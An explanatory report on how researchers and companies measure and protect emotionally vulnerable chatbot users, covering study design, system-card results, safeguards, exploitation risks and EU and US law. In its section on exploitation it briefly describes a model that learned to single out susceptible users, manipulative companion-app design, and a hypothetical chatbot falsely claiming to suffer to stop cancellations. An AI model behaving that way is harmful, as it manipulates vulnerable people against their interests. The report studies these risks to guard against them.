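A random sample contains few vulnerable people, so researchers could deliberately recruit more. If 2% of users are highly vulnerable, a random sample of 2,000 would include about 40 of them. Suppose researchers randomly assigned everyone in that sample to one of two chatbots. They could reliably detect that the choice of chatbot affected vulnerable people differently from others only if the two effects differed by about 0.9 SDs or more. With 1,000 vulnerable people and 1,000 others, they could detect a difference of about 0.25 SDs. They could still estimate the average effect on all users by giving the vulnerable group's result a weight of 2% and the other group's a weight of 98%.

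The main difficulty is finding vulnerable users. Researchers would have to screen 50,000 users at random to find 1,000 vulnerable ones, so they would probably recruit through clinics or companion apps instead, and those recruits may differ from other equally vulnerable people. Keeping participants in a study is also hard. Zhang and colleagues lost touch with most of their Character.AI users within about a year.

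Reporting results by subgroup takes fewer resources, but the subgroups have to be the right ones. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) asked 3,646 people in four countries to rate simulated conversations. Companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a relationship, made people like and trust chatbots less, especially women and older people. But in the first version of the MIT trial's results, older participants became more dependent than younger ones, so a company that relied on the ratings might give older users too little protection. The raters were judging conversations they had not taken part in, and people who dislike companion-like behaviour in someone else's chatbot may still be influenced by it in their own.

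A developer that doesn't know which group is at risk can randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and compare the worst-affected tenth in each. Suppose an update raises dependence by 10 points among the 100 most dependent of 1,000 users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall average rises by one point, but the average for the worst tenth rises by 10. Random assignment is necessary because of regression to the mean: people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average when measured again, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. If scores follow a bell curve, comparing the worst tenths takes nearly four times as many participants as comparing overall averages with the same precision. The comparison also shows only that some people are doing badly, not what they have in common.

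Ethics limits which experiments researchers can run. They can't assign a person with delusions to a chatbot they expect to agree with the delusions. But they can invite people who already use a chatbot to try a version they expect to be safer, or to stop for a while, as in the experiment that blocked ChatGPT for two weeks.

Researchers can also stop a test early if a participant becomes distressed. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), members of stereotyped groups tried to provoke harmful answers from chatbots. Researchers monitored their distress during each session, were ready to end it immediately, and gave them information about mental-health support afterwards. People in severe distress would need at least these protections, and probably a clinician on call.

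### What do companies publish?

In 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of whether the model's replies break company rules on unhealthy emotional dependence on, or attachment to, ChatGPT. (A system card is a company's published account of how it tested a model.) OpenAI describes its later tests as close to a worst case, because they often use very long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly. Such conversations are closer to how someone at risk would use the model than a single question from a stranger is.

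OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports separate results for users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance, eating disorders and self-harm. Astra did better than the previous model in all six. Age is the only user characteristic by which OpenAI splits its results for sensitive conversations, so there is no separate score for replies to people who are lonely, isolated or recovering from an illness. Kempermann and colleagues found that these people might need different answers from the same model.

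Anthropic reported that its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become somewhat worse at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation in its own app. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported mixed results on safety tests that included user wellbeing, and again found that the system prompt helped.

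A safeguard written into an app's instructions to its model protects only people who use that app. Other companies write their own instructions for products built on the same model, so a lonely person using one of those may still get the behaviour the safeguard was meant to prevent. An app's memory or instructions can also make a safe model worse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore compares the chat apps most people use, which researchers have rarely tested, with models as developers access them.

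All these tests assess only the chatbot's replies, so even a perfect score on emotional reliance wouldn't show whether users had become dependent. A company could find that out only by following users over time.

### Safeguards for everyone

The simplest protection is to change the chatbot for all users, for instance by making it less sycophantic. A company can also tell people when an earlier answer was wrong, which made students much less willing to follow a consistently wrong assistant. But it can do this only when it knows the right answer, which it rarely does for questions like whether someone should leave their husband.

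Break reminders are easier to introduce but probably reach few of the most affected users. Average use in the MIT trial was so light that a reminder after three hours of continuous use would hardly ever have appeared. Anxiously attached ChatGPT users also did not stand out for heavy use. A time-based reminder would miss someone who spends five minutes every night asking the chatbot for reassurance.

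Safety changes that apply to all users can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 occasions when companies altered or shut down AI companions, sometimes for safety. Character.AI, for example, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats after a 14-year-old user's suicide. Across these events, users' Reddit posts showed immediate increases in anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language. Several of these increases were larger when the change took away more of the relationship or when the company gave users less help with the transition.

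These figures probably overstate the usual effect, because the researchers included most changes only if users had reacted badly. Reddit posts also can't show the feelings of users who didn't post. But the risk is plausible for anyone who fears abandonment, and part of the remedy is simple. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people that a conversation with an AI was about to end reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those most attached to it. A company that wants a less affectionate chatbot could announce the change and phase it in.

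### Safeguards triggered by signs of vulnerability

The alternative is to respond to signs in the conversation. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers gave a model a running score of how delusional the user's language was and had it adjust its replies, which substantially reduced the escalation of delusional language. Astra's safety tests include a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, since a single message often reveals little.

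*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that companion app users who treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, confided private troubles to it and relied on it to manage their emotions often also depended on it for support. Many people do these things without coming to harm, so a company trying to identify users at risk would need to look for several signs together.

When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false warnings. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Among a million users, a hypothetical detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about seven in eight warnings would be false.

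The proportion of false alarms would be higher for psychosis or mania, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* puts at around 0.07% of weekly users. Safeguards should therefore do little harm to people flagged by mistake. A gentler reply or a question about who else the user can talk to would meet that standard, but locking the account or calling the police would not.

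Personality is an even worse trigger for protections. If a company used the emotional words in people's ChatGPT messages to guess which of two users was more anxiously attached, it would be right only about 60% of the time. What people say about their current state is more useful, and a chatbot can respond to it without inferring their personality.

### Could a company use the same information to exploit people?

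A company that can identify lonely users to protect them can also use that information to sell to them. It could offer a paid subscription just after an emotional conversation, or make its chatbot more affectionate when a lonely user is about to leave. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) documents manipulative design and game-like rewards already in use in five popular companion apps. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out susceptible users even though no one intended it to.

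A chatbot may learn to detect these users even if nobody builds a detector. In a discussion of *AI Induced Psychosis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggests that any AI trained on human feedback will learn to tailor its replies to the person it is talking to. This is probably right, but it doesn't justify keeping a record. A chatbot that notices someone is upset and responds kindly has used the information once, while a file that labels the person as lonely can be sold, leaked or given to the marketing department years later.

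What happens to the information therefore matters more than whether the chatbot detects warning signs. A company could act on those signs during a conversation, delete the record afterwards, and keep it from staff who set prices or try to increase use. It could also let people choose their own protections, such as a less affectionate chatbot, as some gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry. But a safeguard that keeps no record of past conversations can't detect a slow decline over several weeks, and people who are becoming dependent may be the least likely to ask for limits.

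Outsiders also have to be able to check that the company keeps its promises. Otherwise, users have to trust the company's claim that the system built to protect them isn't also being used to keep them online. Testing raises fewer problems, because researchers can ask volunteers about their loneliness or attachment style and use what they learn to improve the chatbot for everyone.

### What does the law protect?

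The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" and seriously distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this, since the Act refers to a system's effect as well as its objective. It has been in force since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

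The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 don't count loneliness as a social situation, although it resembles one, because anyone can be lonely, whatever their social or economic position. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise. Ordinary personality traits, such as introversion or fear of abandonment, fit even less well because they aren't a matter of age, disability or social position. A lasting mental illness that limits someone's life could count as a disability, and a lonely user who is also very old or very poor could qualify because of their age or poverty.

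Lonely people without any of these characteristics may have some protection under a separate ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban also covers people outside vulnerable groups, but only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision. A chatbot might violate it by falsely claiming to be suffering whenever a user tried to cancel a subscription, but would not violate it simply by being pleasant to talk to, even if some users became dependent on it.

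American state laws on companion chatbots mostly protect all users or children. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure, and adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material.

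Both laws respond to one acute sign of vulnerability in users of any age, but neither treats lonely or emotionally dependent adults as a protected group. This may be because a company can check a date of birth much more easily than it can tell whether someone is lonely.
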